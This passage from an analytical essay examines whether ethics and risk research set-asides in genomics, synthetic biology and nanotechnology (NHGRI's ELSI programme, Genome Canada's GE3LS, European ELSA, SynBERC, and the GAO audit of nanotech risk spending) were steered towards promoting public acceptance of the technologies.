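Hanna's count of one may also make the gap look larger than it was. Juengst mentions the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner, who started by asking whether the genome project would damage small independent laboratories. Boyer and McEwen cite early NIH grants for studies of patents and conflicts of interest, and say that intellectual property was an important early subject for the Energy Department's programme. Yet they accept that the NIH programme did not deal with patents adequately until after it set up its research centres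 in 2004. The 1993 law had named patents as a subject for the ethics money, so a legal mandate wasn't enough to get them properly covered for more than a decade.

Dolan and colleagues report that in 2000 an official planning group found another gap, a lack of studies on the broader social implications of knowing more about human genetics. These could include questions that arise outside medical care. Boyer and McEwen give examples from the use of DNA in criminal investigations, immigration cases and family law, but are unsure whether such questions belong in the programme.

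Dolan and colleagues think NHGRI's purpose may partly explain what the planning group found. The institute wants its science to reach patients, so it needs thousands of research volunteers, doctors who adopt the new technology and patients who accept it. A proposal that helps with none of these may seem less urgent. If so, the adoption justification would have influenced which proposals reviewers and officials preferred, without anyone forbidding a subject.

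The planning group found very few legal, philosophical, sociological or economic analyses in the portfolio, and thought that the standard NIH research grant might be responsible. Juengst, who saw the programme from inside, noted that humanities scholars tend to write books and that their methods sound odd on a form designed for laboratory science. An outside panel that assessed the programme for NHGRI also found that it made too little use of methods common in the social and behavioural sciences. A funder with no interest in adoption, but with the same forms and reviewers, might have left much the same gap.

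More evidence may come from an analysis by NHGRI staff of the topics and methods of more than 600 projects from the programme's 35 years, described in NHGRI's *Genomics and Society Working Group Annual Report to Council* (2026). Their advisers discussed the analysis in September 2025, including how to identify gaps and where to publish. A record of the proposals that reviewers turned down would be even more useful, since a topic may be missing because nobody applied to study it. The current call for proposals is broad again. In NHGRI's *Renewal of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications (ELSI) Research* (2026), two of the four research areas are the design of genomic research and its use in healthcare, and the other two are people's values and beliefs about genomics and the role of organisations and groups in it.

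### Attention moved downstream

Juengst describes and tries to answer a more general worry among some bioethicists, that the money would turn critics' attention "downstream," away from the genome project and towards the uses of its results. That would mean more work on questions such as how a doctor should explain a test result, and less on "upstream" questions such as whether the project harms other biology or whether genes deserve so much attention.

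Juengst doubted that grants would silence anyone. He argued that scholars who take the money may feel grateful and those who fail to get it may feel resentful, and that either feeling could bias their conclusions. He thought people should watch for a systematic difference of opinion between the two groups. NIH also let researchers propose their own projects and had other scholars judge them, which limited officials' control over what was studied. When NIH cancelled a conference grant that reviewers had approved, the decision caused a national controversy and NIH reinstated the grant.

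His best evidence was the funded work itself. Dorothy Nelkin, who studied how the media present genetics, later analysed the metaphors genome scientists use to promote their research. The historian Lily Kay criticised the idea of DNA as a code or a book. One geneticist said after a review meeting that he had never seen another federal science programme that "feeds the dogs that bite it."

But Juengst also acknowledged that all four of the programme's priority initiatives were downstream of the genome project. He saw upstream studies, on the history, philosophy and culture of genetics, get harder to fund after Francis Collins succeeded Watson in 1993. These proposals still passed peer review, but staff then had to defend them at greater and greater length before NIH would pay. This shows how an agency can change its portfolio without changing its call for proposals or interfering with its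 reviewers.

Collins, however, seems to have been motivated by concern about harm rather than a wish to sell genetic tests. He had helped search for a breast cancer gene and said he felt responsible for "putting thousands of women at risk of discrimination." He wanted the programme to deal with practical matters first. Obey and a House committee had also demanded practical results, partly to protect the public. Some genome scientists complained that the working group had gone too far into downstream issues such as healthcare reform, and one grumbled that if it wanted to reform healthcare, it should let Hillary Clinton pay. People worried about harm therefore did much to bring about the shift towards near-term, practical questions, and the adoption justification was at most one cause among several.

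### Did the grants steer the field?

Eric Lander was asked whether the genome project would distort molecular biology. "It is much more likely to distort research in bioethics," he replied. *Funding and Forums for ELSI Research* (Morrissey and Walker, 2012) is the most direct test of that idea. Morrissey and Walker collected 642 articles and book chapters from 2003 to 2008 on the ethics and social effects of human genetics. They recorded the topic, method, place of publication and acknowledged funders of each.

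Sixty-six percent of the publications acknowledged no grant. NHGRI was the most common funder, but only 16 percent of the publications named it. Most of this literature therefore did not depend directly on the institute's grants, and a scholar whom NHGRI turned down could still publish. But empirical studies, which collect data through methods such as surveys and interviews, acknowledged grants more often than other work did, and topics also varied with funding. Morrissey and Walker conclude that the money had "a not insignificant influence" on the research agenda.

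That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence, because the same pattern could arise even if the institute had no preferences. A survey costs money, while a philosopher can often write an essay without a grant. If 50 scholars want to run surveys and 50 want to write essays, 40 of the first group and 10 of the second might apply for grants. If the institute funds half of the applicants in each group, it will support 20 surveys and 5 essays. Four fifths of the funded work will be empirical, even though the institute treated every applicant alike and every scholar with enough money did the study they had planned. To tell whether the grants steered scholars' work, one would have to follow the same people before and after they applied, as Mancuso and Broström did in Sweden.

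The figures could also understate the institute's influence. Scholars may not bother to name a funder in book chapters and commentaries. Among journal research articles alone, 41 percent acknowledged funding, compared with 34 percent overall. An institute can also influence people who have no current grant. About 18 percent of the ELSI budget went to training in 2020, and a scholar who learned the subject on an NHGRI fellowship may keep asking the same kinds of questions for decades.

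Walker and Morrissey (2012) sorted the same 642 publications by type in *Charting ELSI's Future Course* and found one dominant approach, which studied the ethical and social issues that follow from advances in genomics. Most researchers who took this approach had advanced training in medicine or the natural sciences. Only 16 percent of the whole sample named NHGRI as a funder, so its grants are unlikely to be the main direct cause of this focus. Doctors may just be writing about what they see in clinics. Morrissey and Walker suspect that career pressures and journals may influence topics more than grants do, and they allow that a grant can sometimes free a scholar from those pressures.

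### The dispute of 1996

Besides awarding grants, the programme had a working group that recommended policies, which brought the group into conflict with the genome centre. In 1992 the House Committee on Government Operations complained that the programme had no effective way to present recommendations to Congress or the government. Collins responded by enlarging the working group and using his own laboratories' budget to pay for two professional staff. Andrews became the group's chair in 1995.

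Early in 1996 Collins vetoed the group's plan for an anthology on behavioural genetics, the study of how genes affect behaviour. Andrews resigned in February. She said the genome centre had interfered with the group's budget and public statements, and that Collins had "begun to stack" the group by adding a genome scientist as a voting member without holding a vote. Collins denied stopping the group from expressing its opinions, but said there had to be some limits because the group was not a free-standing commission.

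The sociologist Troy Duster took over temporarily and asked for the group to become independent. Because scientists were learning to diagnose genetic diseases faster than to treat them, he also thought it absurd to spend 95 percent of the money on mapping genes and 5 percent on the social consequences. He suggested splitting the money equally.

On 30 April Collins and his counterpart at the Energy Department, Ari Patrinos, appointed a committee to evaluate the programme. It reported in December that the working group's mandate was too broad for any single body. It recommended a smaller group to advise on research, better coordination within NIH and a new committee on genetics policy that would report to the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The remaining members of the working group resigned and its work had ended by 1997, but the grants continued.

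Dolan and colleagues give two interpretations of the evaluation without choosing between them. The first is that Collins used it to get rid of a group that had started to set its own agenda. The timing fits, as he appointed the committee within about three months of Andrews's resignation. The groups that followed also had a narrower role, mainly to review the portfolio and suggest priorities. The second is that the evaluation moved policy work to people who were better placed to do it, and the Secretary did set up an advisory committee on genetic testing in 1998. Boyer and McEwen treat the evaluation as part of routine five-year planning and don't mention a dispute.

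The second interpretation has a good deal in its favour. Congress had criticised the arrangement four years earlier, and someone who only wanted to get rid of a troublesome group would probably not have welcomed a committee higher up in the government. But Collins had blocked a particular project before any evaluation began, which showed that he was in charge, whatever he intended by the evaluation. The later outside panel stated that NHGRI's senior leaders and its advisory council are "ultimately responsible" for the programme's priorities. Some critics had argued from the start for an independent commission instead.

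### What the programme achieved

The programme's research on genetic discrimination helped lead to the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which restricts how American health insurers and employers can use genetic information. Some of its findings also went into a government advisory report that was used as evidence against Myriad Genetics, a company with patents on human genes. The Supreme Court ruled against the company, overturning a widely accepted practice. Many others were working towards both results, so it is hard to say how much either depended on ELSI research. The paper *Invigorating ELSI* (2025) calls the programme's influence on policy "controversial" after 35 years.

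The act against discrimination fits either reason for the funding, because people who feel safe from their insurers are more willing to take tests. The programme's work on consent is more informative, because it made genome scientists' work harder. For years, researchers had reused stored blood and tissue without asking the donors again, as long as the samples had no names attached. Scholars funded by the programme questioned this practice, and in 1995 a group that included some of them recommended that researchers get either new consent from the donors or a formal waiver. Many scientists protested that this would be expensive and slow their research, but the recommendations became the basis for many of today's procedures. A later ELSI study found that most donors were happy for scientists to reuse their samples but wanted to be asked.

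The programme intervened in the genome project itself in the same year. The project's scientists discovered that most of the DNA for the first human sequence would come from one anonymous person, and saw no great problem with that. ELSI scholars pointed out that somebody might identify the donor, which would also expose the donor's relatives. Staff and scientists then worked out a procedure for recruiting more donors and getting proper consent, although this may have slowed the research. McEwen told Benowitz that the programme's greatest influence had been on how scientists conduct genomics research.

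This success owed little to the official priorities. According to Juengst, neither the four priority areas nor the list of nine subjects included consent in family studies of genetic disease. Scientists and families with genetic diseases raised questions about it at a conference in 1991, and within about two years the federal office that protects research volunteers had issued new guidance. This is a reason for funders whose priorities lean too far towards applications to leave some money open to unexpected proposals.

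The ethics money thus paid for work that slowed genetics down as well as work that eased its adoption. Nearly all of it concerned what people might do with genetic information. A leaked test result could lead to someone losing a job, but a DNA sequence in a database cannot itself cause a physical accident. A separate body, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which NIH had set up in the 1970s, oversaw the physical safety of genetic engineering experiments. The ELSI programme never had to choose between making a technology work better in everyday use and investigating how it might fail catastrophically.

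## Did later set-asides in biology repeat the pattern?

Several later biology programmes also studied a technology's risks and social effects as part of the effort to develop it. Canada's genomics agency, the European Union, the US Department of Agriculture and an American centre for synthetic biology (the engineering of organisms to new designs) each did this differently. The two American programmes also dealt with physical dangers, which the genome project's ethics funding did not cover.

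| Programme | Stated reason | Share of the money | Home | Subjects | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE3LS, Canada, from 2000 | Increasingly, uptake and economic benefit | A required part of each large project | Genome Canada, which funds the genomics | Ethics of testing, regulation, patents, barriers to uptake | Still running |
| ELSA, later "responsible research and innovation", Europe, from 1994 | Social and ethical questions, later also jobs and competitiveness | Set nationally, for example 4 to 5 percent in Dutch genomics | European Commission and national funders | Ethics, public engagement, education | The second label's EU programme ran until 2020 |
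| Biotechnology risk assessment grants, US, from 1990 | Helping regulators judge engineered organisms | At least 1 percent, later 2 | Department of Agriculture | Spread of engineered genes and organisms | No end date in the law |
| Human practices, SynBERC, US, from 2006 | Studying social implications alongside the engineering | One strand of the centre's work | The synthetic biology centre itself | Ethics, security, collaboration with biologists | A dispute with the centre's leaders |

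### Canada: from ethics to uptake

The Canadian government set up Genome Canada in 2000 to fund large genomics projects, partly because it worried that Canada was less productive than the United States. The agency calls research on social effects GE3LS, which stands for genomics and its ethical, environmental, economic, legal and social aspects. It gradually made this research compulsory rather than reserving a percentage of the budget for it.

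Phillips and Warren (2022), in *Managing Large-Scale Science Research Programs*, compare the rules of the programme's first four main competitions. Peter Phillips has worked within the programme himself, and Genome BC's *Value Addition to Genomics and GE3LS (VALGEN)* lists him as a leader of a GE3LS project on crops. In 2000 each regional centre needed only some programme to deal with social issues. In 2001 scholars could apply for projects devoted entirely to those issues. From 2004 every genomics project needed a GE3LS plan and at least one expert as a partner or adviser. In 2008 applicants had to build GE3LS into the science itself, and had five pages instead of two to discuss it.

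The economic aims grew over the same years. In 2004 Genome Canada announced that it would put much more weight on social and economic benefits. In its 2008 guidelines, it cited products, licences and spin-off companies, and wanted benefits within five years of a project's end. It also suggested that earlier applicants had treated social issues only as an impediment, and asked how attention to these issues could improve the research and increase its benefits. By the 2010 competition, every application had to include actual GE3LS research. Genome Canada's *Corporate Plan 2011–12* (2011) presents this work as a way to address Canadians' concerns and to give genomics the "optimal impact on Canadian prosperity and quality of life."

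The adoption justification was explicit by June 2018. In *2018 Large-Scale Applied Research Project Competition* (2018), a call for projects on farming and fisheries, Genome Canada said it supported GE3LS research to "help promote the use" of genomics. It asked researchers to investigate what might help or hinder uptake, and its sample topics included ways to gain trust and "foster receptivity." Each team had to include future users of the technology, such as companies, producers' associations and regulators. Genome Canada had been moving toward asking researchers to study barriers to uptake since at least 2008.

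A year later the agency offered about $3 million to teams working only on GE3LS. Genome Canada's *Genomics in Society Interdisciplinary Research Teams* (2019) called for research on challenges that affect adoption and uptake, but its suggested topics were broader. They included government oversight of gene editing and the safety and environmental issues raised by using genomics against climate change. One topic combined two motives, covering both research that respects the rights of Indigenous communities and ways to "gain social license for research activities."

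Two of the rules probably mattered as much as the topics. Genome Canada would not pay for laboratory work such as DNA sequencing or protein analysis. A team could use the grant to study how regulators should judge gene-edited cattle, but not to look for unintended changes in the animals' DNA. Teams also had to raise much of their budget from partners. Ontario Genomics' *Genomics in Society Interdisciplinary Research Teams (GiSIRT)* reports that three projects won funding in March 2020, with $2.6 million from Genome Canada and $3.2 million from provincial governments, companies and non-profit organisations. A company has little reason to help pay for a study that might keep its product off the market, although a province or a charity might be willing to.

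One of the three projects was called "Barriers and Opportunities for Commercialization of Gene-Edited Beef and Dairy Products." The projects from the 2004 competition sound different. Ontario Genomics' *Competition III* lists a study, attached to an autism project, of how to tell research participants about results, and a study of attitudes to genetic tests that predict diabetes. Ontario Genomics' *Integrative Biology* says the diabetes study was meant to help ethics boards weigh the risks and benefits of research that tests children. Its purpose was to protect the children, whether or not anyone later sold a test.

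This looks like agenda shift, because both the call and the subjects changed in the direction of the stated reason. But a handful of titles is weak evidence, and these come from different industries, where researchers tend to ask different questions, such as about patients in medicine and markets in beef. The change in the calls is harder to explain this way, because the 2019 call covered health as well as farming and set the same goal for both. A regional programme in British Columbia made a similar change. Its earlier rounds studied how people perceive and value genomic technologies, while the third looked for ways to get fisheries to adopt them, according to Genome BC's *Third intake for Societal Issues Program*.

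Questions about harm remained part of the field. Genome BC's *What is GE³LS Research?* includes effects on other species, air and water among the field's questions. At a workshop held by CIHR, Canada's main funder of health research, participants wanted more work to prevent genetic discrimination and harm to groups, according to the *Health Services, Policy, and GE3LS Research Workshop Report Summary*. GE3LS research as a whole may also have grown because Genome Canada tied it to economic benefit, so questions about harm could have received a smaller share of the funding but no less money. A list of all GE3LS projects with their budgets, sorted by question and industry, would show whether that happened.

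Genome Canada continues to fund GE3LS. The federal government's current agreement with the agency, worth $118.5 million from 2024 to 2032, lists knowledge of these issues as an expected result, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Grants and Contributions*. The emphasis on uptake has also lasted. In a 2026 initiative on natural resources, Génome Québec plans to consider social, ethical and legal matters to help address "barriers to uptake."

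### Working inside someone else's project

Most GE3LS researchers work within a larger genomics project, which may influence them as much as the wording of the call. Genome Canada asked an outside panel to review this arrangement. In Genome Canada's *GE3LS Talk with Dr. Eric Meslin*, the panel's chair says it was asked to assess how effectively the researchers helped genomics reach practical use, and that simply putting one in a laboratory was "not especially impactful." By the standard the panel was given, a researcher who persuaded a team to abandon a harmful application would probably count as a failure.

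American researchers have worked under similar arrangements. In *A conjunctural analysis of the origins of 'embedded ELSI'* (2024), Karabin, Adsit-Morris and colleagues trace how the National Institutes of Health came to favour placing ethics scholars inside large genomics studies. They conclude that the struggles behind this model constrained the scholars' topics, methods and institutional position. As the previous section described, Dolan and colleagues found gaps in the American portfolio even though many of its researchers ran their own projects, so embedding can't be the only cause of a narrow agenda.

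The funding arrangement may also affect the answers. In *Grand challenge*, Greenbaum (2013) relays reports from researchers who felt subtle pressure to reach the right conclusions when their work was a small part of a scientist's grant. He recommends more grants led by ethics researchers. Ethics researchers led the Canadian teams of 2019, but the teams still had to pursue Genome Canada's goal of uptake. Greenbaum's remedy might therefore make findings more honest without widening the range of questions.

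### Europe: a new label

The European Union began funding research on the "ethical, legal and social aspects" (ELSA) of new technologies in 1994. Some member countries and neighbours created their own set-asides. The Dutch government put €189 million into genomics in 2001 and earmarked 4 percent, about €7.6 million, for ELSA research, according to Dolan and colleagues. Norway's more recent biotechnology and nanotechnology programmes allocate 2 to 5 percent to it.

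The European Commission later promoted a different term, "responsible research and innovation," and made it a theme of its whole research programme from 2013 to 2020. Zwart, Landeweerd and van Rooij (2014) argue in *Adapt or perish?* that ELSA researchers already anticipated problems and involved the public, which supporters of the new term stressed. They think the real novelty was the emphasis on economic results: turning research into products, creating jobs and making Europe more competitive. They worry that closer work with industry could lead researchers to absorb industry's aims.

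Funders invented both labels, and Zwart and colleagues expect researchers to fit existing questions to the new one so that they still qualify for money. They think this relabelling makes some questions harder to ask. They say that they analyse concepts and language, not the research itself, so their paper is good evidence that economic aims entered the wording, but it can't show that the projects changed.

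Dolan and colleagues list the themes in the Commission's working definition of the new term as public engagement, open access to research, gender, ethics and science education. None of these is mainly about jobs or sales, which gives some reason to doubt that the change Zwart and colleagues feared took place. The economic language may have changed only how officials justified the programme.

In *We have never been ELSI researchers*, published a month before Zwart and colleagues' paper, Myskja, Nydal and Myhr (2014) objected to another proposed break with the past. They were answering a manifesto for a "post-ELSI" approach from a group that had met in Britain. The group complained that technology projects often cast social scientists as "joyless, humourless 'nay sayers'" who judge the consequences of other people's inventions. Myskja and colleagues replied that researchers had never fitted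 this picture. Many had worked closely with scientists from the start, and the field had grown by adding methods to those it already had. For example, in the Dutch approach called constructive technology assessment, social scientists bring developers and future users together while the technology is still taking shape.

Myskja and colleagues also discuss the opposite accusation, made by the political theorist Langdon Winner, who told the US Congress that researchers on the ethics of new technology tend to choose comfortable questions and that people in bioethics "rarely say 'no'." They reply that some researchers surely do this, which proves little about the field, and that a claim about most researchers would need evidence, which Winner didn't give. This standard is fair, and it applies to predictions about responsible research and innovation as well. It also limits their own defence, which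 gives examples of good work but doesn't count how common such work is. For Europe, then, the change in wording is documented, but showing that the research agenda shifted would require comparing the projects that the Commission funded before and after 2013.

### Engineered crops and engineered microbes

The US Department of Agriculture's set-aside is the most clearly aimed at physical risk. The 1990 farm act required the department to spend at least 1 percent of its biotechnology research money on risk assessment, and Congress raised the minimum to 2 percent in 2002. The law lists subjects including how genes pass from engineered organisms to their wild and farmed relatives, how to monitor the spread of the organisms, and how to manage the risks.

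The grants are meant to help regulators make decisions about releasing engineered organisms into the environment. This purpose falls between preventing harm and promoting adoption, because a regulator can use a study of gene flow to refuse a crop, but companies also need the regulator's approval to sell one. Regulators may be most interested in studies of the products already in front of them, so slow or unfamiliar dangers could get less attention. The text of the law doesn't show whether officials neglected such dangers when they chose projects, so finding out would require comparing the grants year by year.

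Synthetic biology comes closest to catastrophic risk, because someone could use its methods to make a dangerous microbe. According to Myskja and colleagues, Michael Yesley, who took part in the original ELSI programme, thought that the way it was organised tended to suppress certain topics, including biological warfare.

In 2006 the US National Science Foundation began funding the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center, known as SynBERC. The foundation wanted a "social implications" component, but neither its officials nor the scientists were clear about what that meant. The anthropologists Paul Rabinow and Gaymon Bennett negotiated an unusually active role. They called their strand "human practices" and intended to help shape the research while it was under way. They believed that the genome project's funders had supported ethics research only on condition that it stayed downstream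 of the science and dealt with social consequences.

Their attempt ended in a dispute with the centre's leaders, which Rabinow and Bennett describe in their 2012 book *Designing Human Practices*. They had argued that rules for preventing laboratory accidents were not enough, because somebody might deliberately misuse the technology. They wanted the centre to work on preparedness, the ability to respond to dangers that nobody can specify in advance, and thought its leaders did not take such questions seriously enough.

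If they are right, an engineering centre pushed aside the research most directly concerned with catastrophe, even though it had given that research a formal place. But they were parties to the dispute, and the leaders may have objected to their methods or results more than to the subject. SynBERC later ran a policy programme under other people that also dealt with biosecurity. The dispute also doesn't show that a wish for adoption was the cause, since scientists can resent outside supervision whether or not they have anything to sell. Comparing the security projects before and after the change of leadership would help to show whether the centre had rejected the subject or only the people studying it.

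## What happened to nanotechnology's safety and society research?

The United States launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000 to coordinate federal research on materials and devices between about 1 and 100 nanometres in size. By 2013 Congress had provided about $18 billion for this research, according to *Nanotechnology* (Sargent, 2013). Agencies such as the National Science Foundation (NSF) choose the projects and pay for them from their own budgets, and a White House committee coordinates them. Most of the spending goes to developing the technology. A small part pays for research on environmental, health and safety (EHS) effects, and another small part pays social scientists and philosophers to study how the technology might change society.

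### Avoiding another backlash

The programme included social research from the beginning. Schummer (2004), in *Societal and Ethical Implications of Nanotechnology*, thinks that engineers and policymakers had learned from consumers' rejection of genetically modified (GM) organisms and from the debates about the genome project. The historian Cyrus Mody similarly writes in *The larger world of nano* (2008) that people credited the genome project's ethics programme with preventing public fears. The initiative's supporters also expected nanotechnology to change society as much as electricity had, and thought people would need help to prepare.

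Vicki Colvin, a chemist at Rice University who directed a centre studying how nanomaterials behave in the environment and the body, made the case for public trust. According to the House Committee on Science's *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the centre's research was meant to address "barriers that hinder the transition from research to useful technology." In Physics Today's *Scholars Probe Nanotechnology’s Promise and Its Potential Problems* (2004), Colvin praised the genome project for setting money aside and complained that the GM industry "belittled the concerns of the people." Stanley Williams of Hewlett-Packard told the magazine that the field's biggest danger was turning the public against nanotechnology.

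Officials gave the same reason. Philip Bond, an undersecretary at the Department of Commerce, said that "as a business proposition" the government had to identify legitimate ethical issues and deal with them quickly (Fisher and Mahajan, 2006, *Contradictory intent*). In 2005 the president's science advisers wanted governments to address safety concerns "in order to assure the public that nanotechnology products will be safe."

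Colvin's own research shows that justifying safety research as an aid to adoption can fit well with preventing harm. Her field had expected fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, to be inert, but they weren't. She thought a factory that dumped them in a river would probably kill a lot of fish. Her group also found a simple way to make them non-toxic. Testing for toxicity, she said, "does not threaten nanotechnology. It makes it more powerful." Her claim is easier to accept when, as here, the researchers also find a remedy.

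### What Congress required

In 2001 NSF included societal implications in its calls for nanotechnology proposals, but it received few proposals on the subject and funded none. A National Academy of Sciences review, quoted by the House Committee on Science, blamed the design of the calls. NSF had given none of that year's nanotechnology money to its social science directorate, so social scientists had to compete with physicists and engineers or find a place in one of their centres. Studying societal implications was one of six optional activities for applicants, and the committees that judged the centres included no social scientists. The reviewers thought NSF had acted in good faith. By 2003 NSF had begun to require a societal component in proposals for fabrication centres and to involve its social science directorate in judging them.

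The US *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act*, signed in December 2003, lists eleven activities for the national programme, including ensuring that agencies consider ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns as the technology develops. It requires a research programme on those concerns, related work at every new interdisciplinary centre, and public discussions through means such as citizens' panels. The political theorist Langdon Winner had recommended such panels in testimony that April, which NetFuture published in abridged form. Agencies must also combine research on societal concerns with technical research "insofar as possible."

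Unlike the genome project, the act did not set aside a fixed share of the budget for safety and society research, but it did require an annual account of spending on societal and environmental concerns. It authorised money for five agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could receive about $6 million in fiscal year 2006, or 0.7 percent of the five agencies' combined $890 million, though other agencies also funded risk research.

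Fisher and Mahajan point out that the same list of activities also requires the programme to speed up commercial use and keep the United States ahead of other countries. They see an unresolved tension between moving quickly and stopping to consider society's concerns. Still, they thought the act could mark a radical change in policy, because it allowed those concerns to influence the technology while scientists were still developing it. Andrew Maynard, a scientist who became a prominent critic of the government's risk research, described the act in more commercial terms, writing that it recognised that implications need attention "if the rewards are to be realized" (Maynard 2008).

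### What the social scientists did

In fiscal year 2006, federal agencies reported spending $35.7 million on education and on research into ethical, legal and other social questions. That was about 3 percent of all federal nanotechnology research money, according to *Nanotechnology* (2008), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office. The research alone cost less, since the figure includes education.

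NSF, the largest funder of this research, supported a network whose main members were centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The Arizona centre worked on what its researchers called anticipatory governance, which means preparing institutions to notice and influence a technology's effects early. It also held science cafés, where nanotechnologists talked with members of the public.

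A team associated with the Santa Barbara centre surveyed 82 laboratories and manufacturers around the world that made nanomaterials. Mody reports that 43 percent believed their materials posed no special risks, 30 percent described such risks, and 15 percent did not know or lacked information. Those that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces and treat nanomaterial waste separately. The survey could help protect workers, and its results were not good publicity for the industry.

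Mody had heard that some laboratory directors feared social research would make the public aware of nanotechnology's possible risks instead of informing it about the benefits, but he doesn't report that any director stopped a study. Interviews by Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin–Madison are better evidence of scientists' attitudes. None of the nanoscientists she spoke to, most of them physicists and chemists, was particularly worried about the risks, and many were frustrated that the press and public had singled out their field. But nearly all of them got their information about toxicity from the mass media, and only one had read peer-reviewed articles on it.

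Directors might also have feared that social scientists would get in the way. Fisher and Mahajan tested this in a university laboratory where a social researcher worked alongside the scientists. The summary in *Nanotechnology and Society* reports that the researcher did not hamper the scientists' work. The study aimed only to make the scientists aware that they could decide differently, and one of them changed several decisions as a result. The experiment was small, and the people who ran it also judged its success.

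The agenda may have suffered more from officials' mistaken ideas about the public. Mody cites a 2007 survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanoscientists. Among the public, 44 percent expected nanotechnology to reduce privacy and 38 percent feared a loss of American jobs, but only 20 percent expected new health problems. Among the scientists, 30 percent expected health problems and 6 percent feared job losses. Yet the government planned to spend $76.4 million on environmental, health and safety research in 2009, and $40.7 million on education, outreach and all social research.

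Mody thinks officials had misread the dispute over GM crops by overestimating how much toxicity mattered to the public. In his account, people distrusted the companies and regulators, and objected that corporations got the benefits while consumers bore the risks. If he is right, a government that wants public acceptance will fund research on whatever it believes the public fears, and that belief may be wrong. The mistake probably brought toxicology more funding, which Mody considers money well spent.

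### The case against acceptance as the goal

In *Nanotechnology* (Sandler, 2009), the philosopher Ronald Sandler quotes the president's science advisers and calls it a misconception that the point of studying social and ethical issues is to secure public acceptance. He thinks officials hold this view because they want smooth commercialisation and assume that opponents are misinformed. He argues that people's concerns are often neither ignorant nor baseless.

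Sandler's main example is the location of factories. In 2000, people of colour made up 56 percent of the population within 3 kilometres of commercial hazardous waste sites in the United States, and 30 percent elsewhere. New nanotechnology plants could easily follow the same pattern and expose the same neighbourhoods to more pollution. Toxicologists studying particles would not discover this injustice, and a survey of potential customers might not reveal it either, since most of them would live somewhere else.

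He also argues that knowing what is possible or profitable gives scientists and companies no special authority to decide what society should want. Officials who treat an ethical objection as an obstacle to sales have already decided that the sales should go ahead, a decision that the public and its representatives ought to make.

A defender of the programme could reply that officials funded researchers in the hope of gaining acceptance for nanotechnology, but the researchers then studied what they liked. Sandler partly concedes this in *Tiny Technology, Enormous Implications*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he notes how unusual it is for a government to pay people, through NSF, to rethink its own organisation and methods. His evidence for the narrow view comes from the initiative's core documents, where he found that other ethical issues usually got a few sentences at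 the end of a section. He did not count grants, so his work doesn't show how many researchers shared the officials' goal, but his argument about what the goal should be doesn't depend on that number.

### How much risk research was there?

In 2004 Physics Today reported that 11 percent of the initiative's $961 million budget, or about $106 million, went to research on health and the environment. Two years later, the official figure for EHS research was only $37.7 million. The earlier figure probably included uses of nanotechnology in medicine and environmental clean-up, which are easy to confuse with risk research. For example, a project to build a water filter out of nanoparticles concerns the environment even if it doesn't study the risk that the particles escape from the filter and harm fish.

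The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, a research group in Washington, tried to count only the second kind. It built a public inventory of more than 200 projects from eight countries or regions, and estimated that the American government spent $11 million on "highly relevant" risk research in 2005 (Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies, 2006). That was about 1 percent of the initiative's annual budget, according to a report published by the Pew Charitable Trusts, which supported the group. Senators then asked GAO to investigate. Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Requests GAO Review of NNI* reports that they were "extremely concerned" that risk research was not getting enough attention and that nobody could see how much money it received.

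The auditors examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as EHS research in fiscal year 2006. These agencies accounted for 96 percent of the reported spending. Team members independently read project abstracts and grant applications, then discussed doubtful cases with agency officials. The auditors decided that 22 projects were not mainly about risk.

| Agency | Projects reported as EHS research | Reported spending ($ million) | Projects not mainly about risk | Spending on those projects ($ million) |
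|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | 66 | 21.1 | 20 | 6.4 |
| National Institutes of Health | 18 | 5.6 | 0 | 0 |
| National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 23 | 4.3 | 2 | 0.1 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 10 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology | 2 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 119 | 37.0 | 22 | 6.5 |

Many of the 22 projects used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazards. For example, NSF had reported work on water filters, and the occupational safety institute work on sensors for toxic gases. In this case the agencies, rather than the researchers, relabelled the work.

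GAO found a bureaucratic cause. Until 2004 the initiative had a category for environmental improvement, and many of these projects began under it. Officials abolished that category when they reorganised the system in 2005, and created no obvious replacement. Programme managers told the auditors they had put the projects under EHS because no other category fitted better. This explanation is believable and doesn't depend on anyone wanting to exaggerate, although the error did make the government look more careful than it was.

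Almost all of the misreported money came from NSF. About 30 percent of its reported EHS spending was not mainly about risk, compared with less than 1 percent at the other four agencies combined. NSF exists to promote science in general, and it devoted 6 percent of its nanotechnology money to EHS research, compared with 82 percent at the EPA and 100 percent at the occupational safety institute. But NSF's nanotechnology budget was so much larger that it still provided more than half of all reported EHS funding.

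The 97 remaining projects addressed real risks, but unevenly. Forty-three concerned human health and 25 the environment. None focused mainly on the general population's exposure to nanomaterials from factories and products, although the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies had already listed more than 500 consumer products that might contain them. The adoption justification does not easily explain this gap, because an agency that wanted to reassure consumers would have had good reason to study consumer products. Some of the missing work was also happening outside the official total, which excluded 15 risk projects that the Food and Drug Administration paid for out of its operating funds between 2004 and 2007. One of them studied whether particles in sunscreen pass through the skin.

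John Marburger, the president's science adviser, replied for the government. He generally agreed with the findings but said people could reasonably disagree about which projects to count. He wrote that agencies already had more detailed guidance for EHS research than for perhaps any other field, and that small reporting differences did not harm coordination. The health department thought the auditors could have paid more attention to whether the government was spending enough on risk research.

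Maynard's group published a lower figure for the same year. In April 2008 it graded each project listed in the government's new EHS research strategy as highly, substantially, somewhat or marginally relevant to risk. The strategy did not give individual budgets, so the group estimated them from public sources. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* reports 62 highly relevant projects worth $13 million, compared with the $30.5 million GAO had accepted.

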